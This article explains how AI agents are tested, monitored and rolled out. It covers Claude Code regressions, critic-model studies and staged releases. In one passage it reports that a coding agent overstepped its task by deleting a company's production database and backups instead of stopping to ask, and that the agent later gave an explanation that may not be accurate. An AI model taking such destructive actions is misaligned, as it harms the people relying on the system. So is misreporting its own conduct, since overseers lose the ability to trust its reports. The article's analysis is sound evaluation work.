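The first change lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. Internal tests had correctly shown slightly lower quality and much shorter waits, but users preferred the higher quality. No search for failures would have helped, because Anthropic knew about the loss in quality and misjudged how much users would mind.

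The second was a bug in how old reasoning was cleared. Claude Code was supposed to clear it once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but kept doing so on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The change that introduced the bug had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

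A search could have found this bug if it had varied how long the user was away and then continued for several turns. Most simulated users reply within seconds, so ordinary test conversations might never include an hour's pause, no matter how many are run. Reading the code could also have revealed the bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found it when Anthropic later gave the model the faulty change with the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

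The third change was an instruction to keep messages short. Several weeks of tests found no regressions, but a broader set of evaluations run after the complaints showed a 3% drop on one of them. A loss that small is easy to miss even with the right tasks. If an agent normally passes 80% of tasks, a developer needs about 2,900 independent runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 77%.

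In late April 2026, a coding agent in the editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found a credential that didn't match. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume instead of stopping to ask.

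A tester could have recreated this condition with fault injection, by putting the agent in a sandbox with a mismatched credential and leaving within its reach a token that could delete the production data. But nobody knows whether the agent would delete the data in one run out of ten or one out of 10,000, so a short test might have missed the failure. The dangerous combination also depended on how PocketOS had set up its systems, which the model's developer could not have tested in advance.

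Limiting access would have been a more dependable safeguard. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent had production-level access to the cloud provider. A token that worked only in staging would have prevented the deletion however the agent behaved. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking. That may not be the real cause, since a model can also write plausible explanations that are wrong.

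### From finding a failure to fixing it

Teams that find a failure often don't know what to change. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models and found that many could not turn their test results into improvements. They could see that an answer was bad but not whether the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model was responsible. One interviewee avoided this by linking every test to a written requirement, so that a failed test showed which requirement the product had missed.

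A fix may also be too narrow. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner. In one, a logging mistake put error messages where a nightly job expected notes, and the language model turned them into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". The system had 4,286 unit tests, but a person reading the output noticed about 70% of the failures.

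Several repairs did not prevent further failures. Wu fixed a missing import statement in one script, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight others. A helper function written to fix one silent failure caused a worse one, stopping twenty scripts partway through. After Wu wrote a program to scan all the code for a type of mistake found earlier, no recurrences were recorded, although the study ended too soon to show how long this will last.

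Wu also reviewed 15 incidents to see whether the system's automated audit could have prevented them. The audit in place beforehand would have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. Wu judged that, with the checks added afterwards, the audit would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from recurring. In 12 cases, the audit had missed the failure because nobody had thought to check for that kind of failure.

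This is a useful record of how fixes fail, but it can't show that testing is ineffective. Wu counted only failures that got past the tests, so the sample excludes any that the tests prevented. The record also covers only one system, and Wu and Claude, which helped build it, assessed their own work.

### Acting on a correct prediction

A developer can leave a defect in place and use a second model, called a critic, that watches the agent and intervenes when it predicts that the run will fail. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that an accurate critic can make an agent perform much worse.

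Vasudev and colleagues used a small model as a critic, trained on steps from successful and failed runs. Given one step from each kind of run, it rated the step from the failed run as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted a failure, it either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. They tested each response with and without an adjustment to the critic's confidence, which made four versions.

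| Agent's model and tasks | Success without the critic | Success with the critic, across four versions |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1, research questions (HotPotQA) | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, assistant tasks (GAIA) | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| GLM-4.7, research questions | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B, research questions | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B, household simulation (ALFWorld) | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |

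The paper's headline figure, a fall of 26 percentage points, refers to the first row. On the 30 assistant tasks, the same agent lost 30 to 34.5 points.

The critic can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also disrupt one that would have succeeded. If the agent fails with probability *p* on its own, the critic rescues a share *r* of those failures and disrupts a share *d* of the successes, the success rate changes by

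$$pr-(1-p)d$$

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). When an agent rarely fails, a critic has few runs to rescue and many it could disrupt. Suppose the airline's agent fails in 0.5% of conversations, and a critic rescues 80% of those conversations but spoils 1% of the successful ones. The failure rate then rises from 0.5% to about 1.1%. This critic would help only if the agent failed in more than about 1.2% of conversations.

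Intervening only in the runs that were going to fail would have raised success on the research questions by just four to eight percentage points, so better prediction would not have helped much. Most of the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer and abandoned it after being interrupted. Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time with no interruptions, 51% with the critic at its usual setting, and 49% when interrupted at random as often as the critic interrupted it.

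Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot of 50 tasks with and without the critic to estimate *p*, *r* and *d*. In their pilot on the household tasks, *r* was 12% and *d* was 56%, so the critic should help an agent that fails more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and the critic did help in the full test.

That pilot was weaker evidence than it looks. Its published rates match 150 runs in which the critic turned 16 failures into successes and nine successes into failures. If the critic made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 23% of the time. Agents also vary between runs, so some successes would become failures on a second attempt even without a critic. A developer could measure this variation by running the agent twice without the critic, and should use many more than 50 tasks if successes or failures are rare.

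The experiments covered three agents and two crude ways of intervening, so more careful corrections may do better. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor did help, perhaps because the agents it monitored failed more than half the time and it checked most answers only after they were finished. A monitor like Soteria's should also disrupt agents less, because it blocks only calls that would break a rule.

### What each comparison can show

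Randomly assigning customers to the old and new versions of an agent gives the strongest evidence of a change's effect, because the two groups should otherwise be alike. But even this doesn't measure the effect of testing the change before release.

| Comparison | Example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions in the same simulation | DoorDash's redesigned context | The change lowers the failures that the judge detects in those scenarios |
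| Customers randomly assigned to two versions | OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o | The change affects the outcomes the company chose to measure |
| Live use before and after a fix | Ask DoorDash's jargon | The rate changed, because of the fix only if nothing else changed |
| The same tasks with and without a critic | Vasudev and colleagues | The critic raises or lowers success on those tasks |
| Incident reports | Claude Code; Wu | How a failure got past certain tests, but not how many failures the tests stopped |

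None of these comparisons includes similar agents that companies released without the tests, so none measures how many production failures testing prevents. Comparing companies that test a lot with companies that test little would not measure this reliably either, because they probably differ in other ways. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) drew on 20 case studies and a survey of 86 people working on deployed systems. It found that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their agents, and that 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. A company that tests carefully may also limit how many steps its agents take without a person, and that limit, rather than the testing, could prevent the failures.

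Percentages without a comparison are even weaker evidence. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages caused by AI-written code. Most organisations have probably had outages caused by human-written code too, and the figure doesn't show which kind fails more often or whether testing made a difference. It also concerns AI-written code rather than deployed agents.

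A staged rollout can reduce harm even when the tests before it found nothing. DoorDash's 1% rollout produced 175 conversations in seven hours. If a new version failed seriously in one conversation out of 1,000, there would be only a 16% chance of seeing a failure in those 175, so the company would probably not have noticed the problem. Releasing to everyone would have produced about 17,500 conversations and 17 or 18 failures in the same seven hours. Some failures also take time to appear, like the Claude Code bug that began only after an hour's pause. Anthropic now plans to hold risky changes for a trial period before releasing them gradually.
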